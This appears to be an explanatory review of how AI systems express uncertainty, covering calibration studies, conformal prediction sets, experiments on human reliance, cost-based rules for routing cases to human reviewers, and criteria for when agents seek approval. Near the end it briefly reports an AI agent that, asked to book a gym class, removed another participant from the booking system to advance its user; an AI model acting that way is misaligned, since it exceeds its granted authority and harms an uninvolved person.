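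The researchers' baseline is 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% confidence. (A quarter of the guesses are right and contribute 0.75² each, and the rest contribute 0.25² each.) Five of the 15 models did worse than this. However, the baseline is strange, because it is easier to be calibrated about pure guesses than about questions one gets right two-thirds of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 did slightly worse than the baseline even though its confidence was clearly informative.

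The comparison with people is weak because the human tester was a single volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. The questions were also meant to provoke particular kinds of error, so the results may not carry over to medical or office work.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested newer models on a task closer to office work, answering questions from a folder of synthetic financial documents. When the folder held only relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave an average confidence of 98.5% and was right 82.9% of the time. All 123 of its answers had a stated confidence between 90% and 100%. Claude Fable 5's answers in that range averaged 94.5% confidence and were right 94.8% of the time. When the folder also held irrelevant documents, Fable 5 became slightly overconfident, with 93.5% confidence and 88.9% accuracy.

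There were only 41 questions, each asked three times. The automatic grader also sometimes marked right answers wrong because of their format, such as a date written differently, which made the models look more overconfident than they were. Across all six models in the harder condition, 72% of the answers originally marked wrong had a confidence of at least 80%, but after a provisional regrading, only about half of the wrong answers did.

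The largest gap between confidence and results comes from research mathematics. For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (November 2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It gave a probability for each, then spent almost three weeks working on them. After the researchers removed problems that turned out to be already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's probabilities implied that it would settle about 54 of these. It settled nine, all with proofs checked by a computer program.

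| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's forecasts averaged 61.7%, but it solved only 10.3% of the problems. The Brier score was 0.351 and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513. However, the AUROC was 0.714, so a solved problem had a higher forecast than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. A mathematician could use the forecasts to decide which problems to try first, but could not take the percentages literally. The model solved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more (24%) and five of the other 70 (7%).

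The design probably exaggerates the overconfidence. If a forecaster's estimates contain random error, choosing the problems with high estimates means choosing many that it has overestimated. The forecasts also predicted whether the model would find a proof, which is different from confidence in an answer it has already given. The AUROC is based on nine successes, several of them on closely linked problems.

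A model whose confidence is usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones on one task may not show the same pattern on another. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a narrow case study, tested how well six frontier models judged the age of an author. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or higher when it was wrong. An organization that plans to rely on a model's confidence would need to test it on the kind of cases the organization handles.

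The newest models seem to have no published calibration figures yet. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and three Gemini 4 models (Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) among that month's releases, and none of them appears in *Confidence Bench*, Sánchez's audit or the conjecture study. Calibration figures would take little work to produce. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that a calibration score needs only a confidence and a right-or-wrong judgment for each answer, which most benchmarks already provide.

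### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses confidence scores, even badly calibrated ones, to produce a list of answers called a prediction set. The set contains the right answer at a rate the user chooses, such as 90% of the time. This rate is called the set's coverage.

Developers of software that names skin conditions from photographs might have records of 99 past patients whose diagnoses doctors have confirmed. The developers must hold out these records, which means not training the software on them.

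1. For each held-out patient, compute a score of 1 minus the probability the software gave to the true diagnosis. If it gave eczema 70% and the patient had eczema, the score is 0.30. A high score means the truth surprised the software.
2. Choose the share of misses to tolerate, α. For 90% coverage, α = 0.1.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.85.
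4. For a new patient, score every possible diagnosis in the same way and keep those at or below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, this keeps every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

If the software assigns a new patient probabilities of 55% for eczema, 30% for psoriasis, 10% for melanoma and 5% for a fungal infection, the set contains eczema and psoriasis. If eczema is at 92%, the set contains only eczema, and if all four diagnoses are between 20% and 30%, it contains all four. A larger set means the software is more uncertain. But the method treats every missed diagnosis as equally serious, so it leaves out melanoma at 10% just as it would leave out a harmless rash at 10%.

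The guarantee assumes that the new patient is like the 99 others. The score of the new patient's true diagnosis is then equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. It falls in the first 90 positions 90% of the time, and in those cases the true diagnosis is in the set. The formula uses n + 1 because the new patient counts as one of the group. With only eight past patients, the cutoff would be the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the set would have to include every diagnosis.

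The counting argument doesn't require the software's probabilities to be calibrated or even sensible, but the lists will be short only if the software is good at telling correct diagnoses from incorrect ones. Software that scored 20 possible diagnoses at random would still reach 90% coverage, by listing about 18 of them each time.

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, measured coverage on three tasks, using a refined version of the score:

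| Task | Possible answers | Target coverage | Measured coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs | 20 | 93.5% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 10 | 91.5% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Types of names in sentences | 10 | 97.9% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

Always listing the model's top three answers gave slightly higher coverage (95.0%, 94.4% and 98.3%), but those lists were longer on average and did not show which cases were difficult.

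The same method gives a confidence range for a numerical estimate. Suppose the software predicts how many days a patient will stay in hospital. The score is then the size of the error, |actual − predicted|. If the 90th smallest of 99 past errors is 4 days and the prediction for a new patient is 10 days, the range is 6 to 14 days.

In this simple version, every patient gets a range of the same width. To widen it for difficult cases, developers can divide each past error by the software's estimate of its likely size, and rank those ratios instead. If the 90th smallest ratio is 2, a patient with an expected error of one day gets a range of two days either side of the prediction, and a patient with an expected error of three days gets six days either side.

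### What 90% coverage leaves out

The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the held-out ones. Formally, the cases must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling old and new together would not change their statistical pattern. A clinic breaks this assumption if it buys a different camera or starts to see older patients, and coverage can then fall below 90% with no change on the screen. Hullman and colleagues describe methods that reweight the past cases, which requires some knowledge of how the cases have changed, and methods that adjust the threshold as misses come in, which requires someone to find out the right answers.

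The 90% is also an average over many possible sets of held-out cases. A threshold calculated from 99 cases typically has long-run coverage within about three percentage points of 90%, and 9,900 cases narrow that to about 0.3 points.

Coverage can differ greatly between groups even when it is exactly 90% overall. Suppose 800 of a clinic's next 1,000 patients have light skin and 200 have dark skin, and the software was trained mostly on photographs of light skin. If the sets contain the true diagnosis for 95% of the first group and 70% of the second, they cover 760 + 140 = 900 patients, which meets the 90% target. But the patients with dark skin, a fifth of the total, account for 60 of the 100 misses.

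Developers can guarantee the chosen coverage within each group by computing a separate threshold for each one. To do this, they need enough held-out cases from every group and must know in advance which groups matter. Guaranteeing 90% coverage for each individual is impossible without assumptions about how the data are distributed. Hullman and colleagues note that published work still sometimes describes prediction sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. A doctor would make the same mistake by assuming that a particular patient's set has a 90% chance of containing the correct answer.

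## Do people decide better when they are shown uncertainty?

When people are shown how uncertain an AI system is, they usually treat its answers differently, but often do not make better decisions. A display of uncertainty prevents errors only if it makes people doubt wrong answers more than right ones, and they can then come up with better answers.

### Five ways to show one prediction

Suppose software predicts how long a hospital patient will stay, and a nurse has to decide when to promise the bed to someone else. The software could show her the same prediction in five ways.

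| Form | What the nurse sees | What she can infer | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 10 days | The software's best guess | How far off it might be |
| Percentage | 80% chance of leaving by day 12 | About one such patient in five will stay longer | How much longer |
| Range | 6 to 14 days (90% range) | A stay of three weeks is unlikely | Which days in the range are likelier |
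| Prediction set | First or second week (90% coverage) | A third week is unlikely | Which of the two weeks is likelier |
| Hedged sentence | "About 10 days, but I'm not sure" | The guess could be wrong | How likely that is |

The percentage is the easiest to act on. If breaking a promise is three times as bad as leaving the bed empty, she should promise the bed for day 13 whenever the chance that it will be free is above 75%. With the other four forms, she has to guess that chance. Even the percentage helps only if it is calibrated and she reads it correctly.

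### A trial of prediction sets

The preregistered trial by Cresswell and colleagues is good evidence that showing uncertainty can help. They gave 450 paid online participants one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, picking the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. In each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's top three answers, and 50 saw a conformal prediction set, a list of answers that gets longer when the model is less certain. The two kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often. Participants practised on 20 examples and saw the correct answer after every question.

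The screen also showed the coverage before the list of options, for example "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of". This wording applies an average rate to a single set, which is the misreading that Hullman and colleagues warn about.

The table gives the differences in accuracy as Cohen's d, which can be read in the same way as Hedges' g.

| Comparison | Photographs | Emotions | Names |
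|---|---|---|---|
| Three suggestions against no help | 0.3 (not significant) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Conformal sets against no help | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Conformal sets against three suggestions | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

People were more accurate with conformal sets than with either alternative on every task. On the emotions task, people given conformal sets were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people given three suggestions, so an effect of 0.4 meant about four more right answers per hundred. Conformal sets did not consistently make people faster.

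The model alone was right 67.2% of the time on the emotions task, eight points more than the people it was helping. It also beat every group on the names task. People with conformal sets did better than the model only on the photographs, where even people with no help beat it. This fits the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which human-AI pairs beat the AI alone mainly when the person was the more accurate of the two.

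The trial doesn't establish why the sets worked. Their length varied, which signals uncertainty, but they also averaged fewer than three answers. In a follow-up with longer sets and the same target coverage, accuracy on the emotions task fell to 56.9%, mainly because fewer sets contained a single answer. The trial shows that a list of varying length is better than a fixed list. But no group saw only the model's best answer, with or without a percentage, so a plain percentage might have worked as well.

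### What should someone do with a set?

Hullman and colleagues object that the best way to use a prediction set isn't well defined. A decision maker can use calibrated probabilities to weigh the options, but a set doesn't show which of its members are more credible, so each person has to invent a strategy for choosing among them.

The problem is clearest when some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose missing a melanoma is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Then a biopsy is worthwhile if the chance of melanoma is above about 2%. In the earlier skin example, the set included every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. If melanoma is missing, the doctor can't tell from the set whether its probability is 14%, which calls for a biopsy, or 0.1%, which doesn't.

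Hullman and colleagues note that sets suit one kind of decision maker, someone who wants the best possible outcome in the worst case. They also accept that a set could help a busy doctor notice possibilities she might have overlooked.

The objection doesn't undermine the trial's results, because participants could choose between the options by looking at the photograph or comment themselves, and every mistake counted the same. But medicine may meet neither condition, so the objection is a reason to doubt that the results apply there.

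### When people and the AI struggle with the same cases

Showing people a confidence percentage may not improve their decisions, even if they understand it and use it sensibly. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, describe a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. Their decisions did not improve, because the AI's low-confidence cases were difficult for them too.

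In a simple example, an AI system handles 100 cases and reports high confidence in 80 of them. Two reviewers, A and B, each get 80 of the 100 right on their own. With the AI's help, both follow its high-confidence answers and use their own judgment on the rest.

| | Right on the 80 high-confidence cases | Right on the 20 low-confidence cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 76 | 10 | 86 |
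| Reviewer A alone | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Reviewer B alone | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Reviewer A with the AI | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| Reviewer B with the AI | 76 | 16 | 92 |

Both reviewers score higher with the AI than they do alone, but only B also scores higher than the AI alone. A finds the same cases hard as the AI does, so handing those cases to A doesn't raise the total. A reviewer who got only eight of the 20 right would lower the total to 84. An organization that wants to know whether a confidence display will help should test its reviewers on the low-confidence cases, because their overall accuracy can't distinguish A from B.

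The participants in the prediction-set trial looked more like reviewer A. People without help did worse on the examples for which the model produced longer sets, so the same examples tended to be hard for both. The conformal sets helped most when they contained a single answer. This suggests that people gained mainly by adopting the model's high-confidence answers, and less by correcting it when its confidence was low, although Cresswell and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance.

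By contrast, *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) found that trivia teams with AI did better than either the people or the AI systems alone. In its tournaments, 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI systems. Each team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The question writers aimed to make people and AI systems struggle with different things. For example, people find it hard to recall precise facts, while AI systems have trouble with indirect cultural references.

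The confidence scores don't seem to explain this success. When people and AI disagreed, using the scores to pick the right answer worked little better than chance. One question, for example, asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One system answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other answered nitrogen, correctly, with 87%. The team had already answered nitrogen and kept that answer.

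Teams did worse when an AI system shared their mistake. If their first answer was wrong and one of the two systems gave the same answer, they failed to adopt a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. People therefore have an opportunity to improve when the AI makes different errors from theirs, but they still have to recognize which answer is better. The questions were also chosen to make people and AI complement each other, so ordinary work may offer fewer such opportunities.

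### Marking uncertainty inside an answer

A long answer from a language model can mix well-supported claims with guesses. A single confidence score doesn't show which are which, so marking the doubtful parts might help people check them. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people who had at least an undergraduate degree and didn't work in medicine. Each person answered eight difficult medical questions, reading a prepared answer from GPT-4o mini before giving their own. Four of the eight prepared answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

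One group saw no uncertainty, and a second saw one score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. A fourth saw uncertain words highlighted in red. No display made people significantly more accurate:

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
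| Whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Separate arguments | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Individual words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the AI more, though a warning should make them agree less. They accepted 88.6% of the right answers with the highlights, up from 82.7% with no display, and 57.3% of the wrong ones, up from 51.7%. Under-reliance (rejecting right answers) fell by almost as much as over-reliance (accepting wrong ones) rose. Because half of the answers were wrong, the two effects almost cancelled out.

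The same shift would reduce errors if the AI were more accurate. If 10% of the AI's answers were wrong and people accepted right and wrong answers at these rates, their error rate would fall from about 21% to 16%, though the AI alone would still do better, at 10%. A display that makes people follow an AI more, whether or not it is right, helps only if the AI is accurate enough.

The diagram of separate arguments did not change agreement, but it reduced checking. With the diagram, people clicked a link on an estimated 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% with no display, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. It is unclear how much link-clicking fell, because the paper's breakdown by right and wrong answers gives much lower rates for the same group. One participant saw no need to check because the tool seemed to summarize all the key information.

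This group did check more selectively, searching about twice as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. People who saw no display did not search significantly more when the AI was wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without outside help. A less favorable explanation is that the diagram made the answer look already checked. Accuracy barely changed, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

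The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the level of detail, because the displays differed in other ways. The highlights came from token probabilities, while the other two displays used confidence stated by the model, and each had its own graphic design. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not select answers for the quality of their uncertainty estimates, so the displays may have failed partly because they had little accurate information to show.

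### Hedges in the right and wrong places

The wording of a hedge can also affect how much people rely on an answer. Villavicencio and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers. An impersonal statement of uncertainty was less effective.

Poelitz and colleagues separated the effect of hedging from the quality of the uncertainty behind it. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI places the one it thinks the person means. The AI can see the pieces, but the person can't see the result. The study's 210 participants took the position of the person describing the pieces. After each move, they read the AI's message and chose whether to accept the move or do something else, such as undo it or ask for an explanation.

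The table shows how often people accepted right and wrong moves with each of four versions of the message. The last column combines these figures, taking into account that the AI chose the right piece on only 36% of the moves in this study.

| Message | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Good responses per 100 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0% | 78.3% | 43 |
| With a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 56 |
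| With the description, and hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 67 |
| With the description, and hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 54 |

People who read the original messages could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description helped because readers could compare it with the piece they wanted. The researchers also used the answer key to add hedges to wrong moves, which helped further even though only about half of those moves had one.

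The last version is closer to what a product could do, because no real system has an answer key. It added a hedge whenever the AI spread its probabilities widely across the available pieces. Compared with the description alone, these hedges lowered people's acceptance of wrong moves by 7 percentage points and of right moves by 18. They did more harm than good because the AI's uncertainty here was no better than chance at telling right moves from wrong ones (AUROC 0.5).

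The recorded moves came from GPT-4.1, but the problem was not limited to that model. When Poelitz and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on a wider set of moves, the AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.66. The human results are also limited because people judged recordings and their choices had no effect on the game. In live play, a person who asked about a hedged move would get a reply, which might make even a badly placed hedge more useful.

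### Ranges that planners misread

Showing uncertainty doesn't help reviewers who misread it. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a forecasting tool with 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom planned shifts as ward managers or their assistants. The tool forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent over the next 30 days. One version showed only a line. Another added a shaded band showing the 95% range and a button that explained that a wider band meant a less certain forecast.

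Participants named the days that fitted a description, and the researchers scored their answers from 0 to 1, counting both wrong and missed days against them. For days on which the shift plan needed changing, the average score was 0.96 without the band and 0.94 with it. But the average was 0.38 when participants were asked for the days with the least uncertain forecast of care demand, which required only finding the narrowest part of the band. For the days with the most uncertain forecast of absences, it was 0.31.

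The band also lowered participants' average confidence in their decisions, which was 5.00 out of 7 without it and 3.94 with it. Lower confidence would be useful if it made planners more careful where the forecast was weak, but they can't do this if they are unable to find the weak points. Confidence had no significant relation to how well participants answered the questions.

A third version added a comparison of last month's forecasts with what happened. Confidence was 4.44 with this version, not significantly different from either of the others. Participants found more of the days with the most uncertain absence forecasts, but they always used this version last, so practice may explain the improvement. The study had only 16 participants, so it is better evidence that experienced staff can misread a range than of how often they do.

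Other formats may be easier to understand. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a skin cancer screening experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people adjusted their reliance on the AI more appropriately when the display showed uncertainty as a frequency, such as "8 out of 10 cases".

### Rejecting a confident accusation

People may understand a confident answer and still reject it because of what accepting it would mean. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged whether written accounts of events such as operations and car accidents were true. With each account, they saw the verdict of a supposed lie-detection AI on a scale from −50 (a lie) to +50 (true), with values further from zero indicating more confidence. They gave their own verdict on the same scale. The AI was right 89% of the time for some participants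 and 54% of the time for others.

People generally moved further from the AI's verdict that an account was a lie when the AI was more confident in it. The researchers had expected people with the accurate AI to stay closer to its confident verdicts. On average, people's verdicts were 19 points closer to "true" than the AI's when it called an account a lie, but only 5 points closer to "lie" when it called an account true.

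The scale could explain part of this, because a verdict near either end leaves more room to move away. But how far people moved from "true" verdicts did not vary significantly with confidence, even though a confident "true" leaves as much room as a confident "lie". Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume others are honest by default, and that calling someone a liar has negative social consequences. Participants who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies also moved further from its verdicts.

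People made the results worse when they departed from the accurate AI's judgments. On a measure equivalent to AUROC, that AI alone scored 0.90 at separating true accounts from false ones, while people using it scored 0.76. People using the inaccurate AI scored 0.57, not significantly better than the 0.54 it scored alone.

The researchers assigned the confidence levels at random, so a very confident verdict was no more likely to be right than an indecisive one. The experiment therefore does not show that people ignored useful information about confidence. Participants' losses came from departing from an AI that was usually right. The same reluctance could matter in jobs where accepting the AI's output means accusing someone, such as reviewing insurance claims for fraud, although participants in this study faced no real accused person.

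### When a display helped

The displays that improved decisions showed a signal strongly related to whether the AI was right. That signal came from an answer key in the puzzle study and from an accurate model in the prediction-set trial. When Cresswell and colleagues replaced the photograph model, which was right 83.3% of the time, with one right 61.1% of the time, people gained much less from conformal sets. The weaker model produced fewer single-answer sets, which were the easiest to use.

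People also needed useful knowledge of their own when the AI was unsure. The trivia teams knew things that the AI systems didn't, and readers of the precise puzzle messages knew which piece they wanted. Most of the people answering medical questions had no such knowledge. They could search the web, but the researchers had chosen questions that a search would not easily answer.

Experience with the AI may matter as much as the display. Poelitz and colleagues cite research by Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that people's acceptance of an AI's answers depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the AI's stated confidence. In the prediction-set trial, people saw the correct answer after every case. The trivia teams could see which AI systems were right over many rounds, and the teams' share of wrong answers fell from 28% to 18% in that time. Neither study tested the same display without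 feedback, so the gains may be smaller for reviewers who rarely find out whether the AI was right.

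## Which decisions and actions should need a person's approval?

A person should review a decision when the review prevents enough harm to justify its cost. An organization can often estimate both in money when an AI system gives advice, but usually can't when an AI agent takes actions, so designers rely on criteria such as whether anyone can undo the action.

### A threshold for advice

Suppose a system gives an answer with calibrated confidence p, and a wrong answer costs L. A person who decides instead is wrong at rate h on cases like this one, and their time costs r. The expected costs are:

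AI decides: (1 − p)L

Person decides: hL + r

The person is the cheaper choice when (1 − p)L is larger than hL + r. Dividing by L and rearranging gives the routing rule (routing means deciding case by case whether the system acts alone):

send the case to a person when p < 1 − h − r/L

The table applies the rule to a person who is wrong 4% of the time and whose review costs $50. The middle columns show the expected costs when the AI is 90% confident.

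| Loss from an error | AI decides | Person decides | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $50 | $70 | 86% |
| $10,000 | $1,000 | $450 | 95.5% |
| $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $40,050 | 96.0% |

At 90% confidence, the $500 case should stay with the AI and the other two should go to the person. The threshold rises with the stakes but never passes 96%, however large the loss. Above 96% confidence, the person makes more mistakes than the AI, so sending the case to the person makes a costly error more likely. An organization that wants more protection for its most expensive decisions has to lower the reviewers' error rate, h, for example by giving them more time or adding a second reviewer.

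The rule depends on p being calibrated. If answers given with 97% confidence are right only 90% of the time, the rule still leaves those $10,000 cases to the AI, at an average cost of $1,000 each instead of $450 with review. In Sánchez's test on financial documents, where GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident, a threshold of 95.5% would have let most of its answers through without review.

The value of h is harder to get right. It has to be the reviewers' error rate on the cases they would receive, which are often harder than average, and with the information they would see on the screen. A reviewer who is wrong 4% of the time overall may be wrong 12% of the time on the AI's doubtful cases. The threshold for a $10,000 loss then drops to 87.5%, so the case at 90% should be left to the AI. Seeing the AI's answer can also lower h by giving the reviewer information, or raise it by discouraging checking.

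The rule also assumes there are enough reviewers. If there aren't, the organization should rank cases by what a review would save, (1 − p − h)L − r, rather than by the AI's uncertainty alone. With h back at 4%, reviewing a $500 case at 80% confidence saves $30, while reviewing a $10,000 case at 92% saves $350. If managers still send reviewers every case below the threshold, the reviewers will have to hurry, and h will rise.

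### Learning who is more likely to be right

Using a single h means treating all cases at the same confidence alike, though people may find some easy and others nearly impossible. Learned routing estimates h separately for each case. Developers collect past cases for which they know the AI's answer, a person's answer and the correct answer. They then train a second model on these cases to predict from the details of a new case whether a person would get it right.

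Suppose the AI is 90% confident about each of two scans, and an error on either would cost $10,000. The first scan shows a surgical scar, which radiologists misread 2% of the time. The second shows a faint shadow, which they misread 15% of the time. The confidence the AI needs to decide without a radiologist is 97.5% for the scar and 84.5% for the shadow, so a radiologist should read the first scan and the AI should decide about the second.

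The weakness of this approach is that people may behave differently once the routing changes. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, criticize earlier work on routing, which they call algorithmic triage, for ignoring this. (Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the radiologist experiment.) They propose a method that needs two measurements:

1. How often the AI gives each level of confidence.
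2. How accurate people are when they see each level.

For a true-or-false question, the AI's accuracy can be calculated from its confidence. If it gives a statement an 80% chance of being true, answering "true" is right 80% of the time, and if it gives 20%, answering "false" is right 80% of the time. The designer compares this with people's measured accuracy at the same confidence level and gives the decision to whichever is more accurate. People's measured accuracy already includes the effects of any overconfidence or loss of effort, so the designer doesn't need to know why people make mistakes.

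The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how it is worded or which other cases the AI has kept. Agarwal and colleagues tested this in the fact-checking experiment that the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy discussed. In July 2024, 1,501 online participants each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia. They saw GPT-4o's calibrated probability that each statement was true, could search the web, and earned more for accurate answers.

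Participants were more accurate than the AI only when it rated a statement between 33% and 69% likely to be true. Outside that range, they would have done better by following the AI. At 50%, where the AI could do no better than chance, they were right 62% of the time. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certainly true than when the AI rated it 50% likely, but they lost little accuracy by doing so.

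The researchers used these figures to predict how five arrangements would perform, then tested all five on new participants. The table also includes the AI working alone.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Person decides without the AI | 68.9% |
| Person decides every case and sees the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| Person decides every case and sees one of three rough probabilities | 72.5% |
| AI decides every case | 73.3% |
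| AI decides confident cases, person decides the rest unaided | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, person decides the rest and sees its probability | 74.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The largest error was for people working without the AI, who did better than predicted, probably because the statements that were easy for GPT-4o were also somewhat easier for people. Data from unaided people, which a triage approach would use, gave worse predictions. For statements the AI rated as probably false, those data predicted 61% accuracy, but participants who saw that signal reached 73%.

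The two best arrangements did not differ significantly, so nearly all the gain came from dividing the cases and almost none from showing people the AI's probability. The best arrangement also cut the average human time per statement by more than half. Hardly any experiments in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues had divided the work in advance, so this result helps fill a large gap. However, the participants were amateurs checking neutral statements, and every mistake counted equally.

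Agarwal and colleagues also estimated results for GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, without running a new experiment. The best arrangement would send people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would beat the AI alone by only 0.4 points. Having people decide every case would lower accuracy by more than three points. These estimates place no value on people's time. Giving it even a modest value would move many of the remaining statements to the AI, because most of them would be close to the edge of the range, where the gain from human review is small.

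### One reader or two

The strongest field evidence on routing comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where the choice was between one human reader and two. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, but the second reading is a lot of work for what it adds. Lång (2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or about one for every 2,300 extra readings.

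The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. If the software failed to analyse a mammogram, two radiologists read it as usual.

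*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results, which concern the cancers that screening missed. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years of the last.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
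| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Healthy women recalled for tests | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't prove a reduction. It did rule out an increase of 20% or more, as it was designed to do.

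The result can't be credited to routing alone, because the software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms with scores of 8 or more and showed radiologists the risk scores as they read. No group had routing without this help. A single reader per mammogram would have been unlikely to find many more cancers without the scores and marks, so they probably explain much of the rise in cancers found, while routing explains the saving in work.

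The trial also did not test leaving decisions to the AI, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The radiologists' judgment affected which women were recalled. The software flagged the riskiest 1.2% of mammograms, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. It is also uncertain whether the same procedure would work elsewhere, since the trial used one AI product and one make of mammography machine, in a country that recalls few women.

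### Which actions are high-stakes

An agent about to delete a folder seldom has a calibrated probability that its user wants this, or an estimate of how much harm a mistake would do. Four questions can help estimate both: whether anyone can undo the action, how bad a mistake would be, whether the action affects anyone besides the user, and whether the user asked for it. The first three answers indicate the size of L, and the last is a rough guide to p.

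Applied to six everyday actions, they give a simple set of rules:

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Harm if wrong | Affects others? | Did the user ask for it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the inbox for a flight time | Nothing changes | Very low | No | Yes | Run |
| Move 40 newsletters to the trash | Yes, for 30 days | Low | No | Yes | Run, then list them |
| Permanently delete a photo folder | No | High | Perhaps family | Only to "tidy up" | Ask |
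| Email a client | No | Moderate | Yes | Yes, but not in these words | Ask |
| Pay $900 to a new supplier | Rarely | High | Yes | Yes, but not to this account | Ask |
| Cancel a stranger's gym booking | Only with the gym's help | Moderate | Yes | No | Refuse |

Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* reports a real case like the one in the last row, in which an agent removed another participant while trying to move its user up the waitlist. The user's approval would not have been enough, because the place belonged to someone else.

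Software practitioners weigh similar factors when an agent asks for permission. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and found that their decisions depended on the risk and scope of the action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where it was running. The same command to delete files is riskier on a live system than in a disposable test copy, for example. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools show more clearly whether an action can be undone, and separate what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. Someone who connects an agent to their email has allowed it to send messages, but has not asked it to send any particular one.

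These questions can miss two kinds of action. Reading a bank statement changes nothing, so it looks reversible, but nobody can take back the information once the agent has passed it on. An action that is harmless once may also be serious when repeated many times. An agent that is allowed to archive one email without asking can archive thousands one at a time, unless the rule also limits the total.

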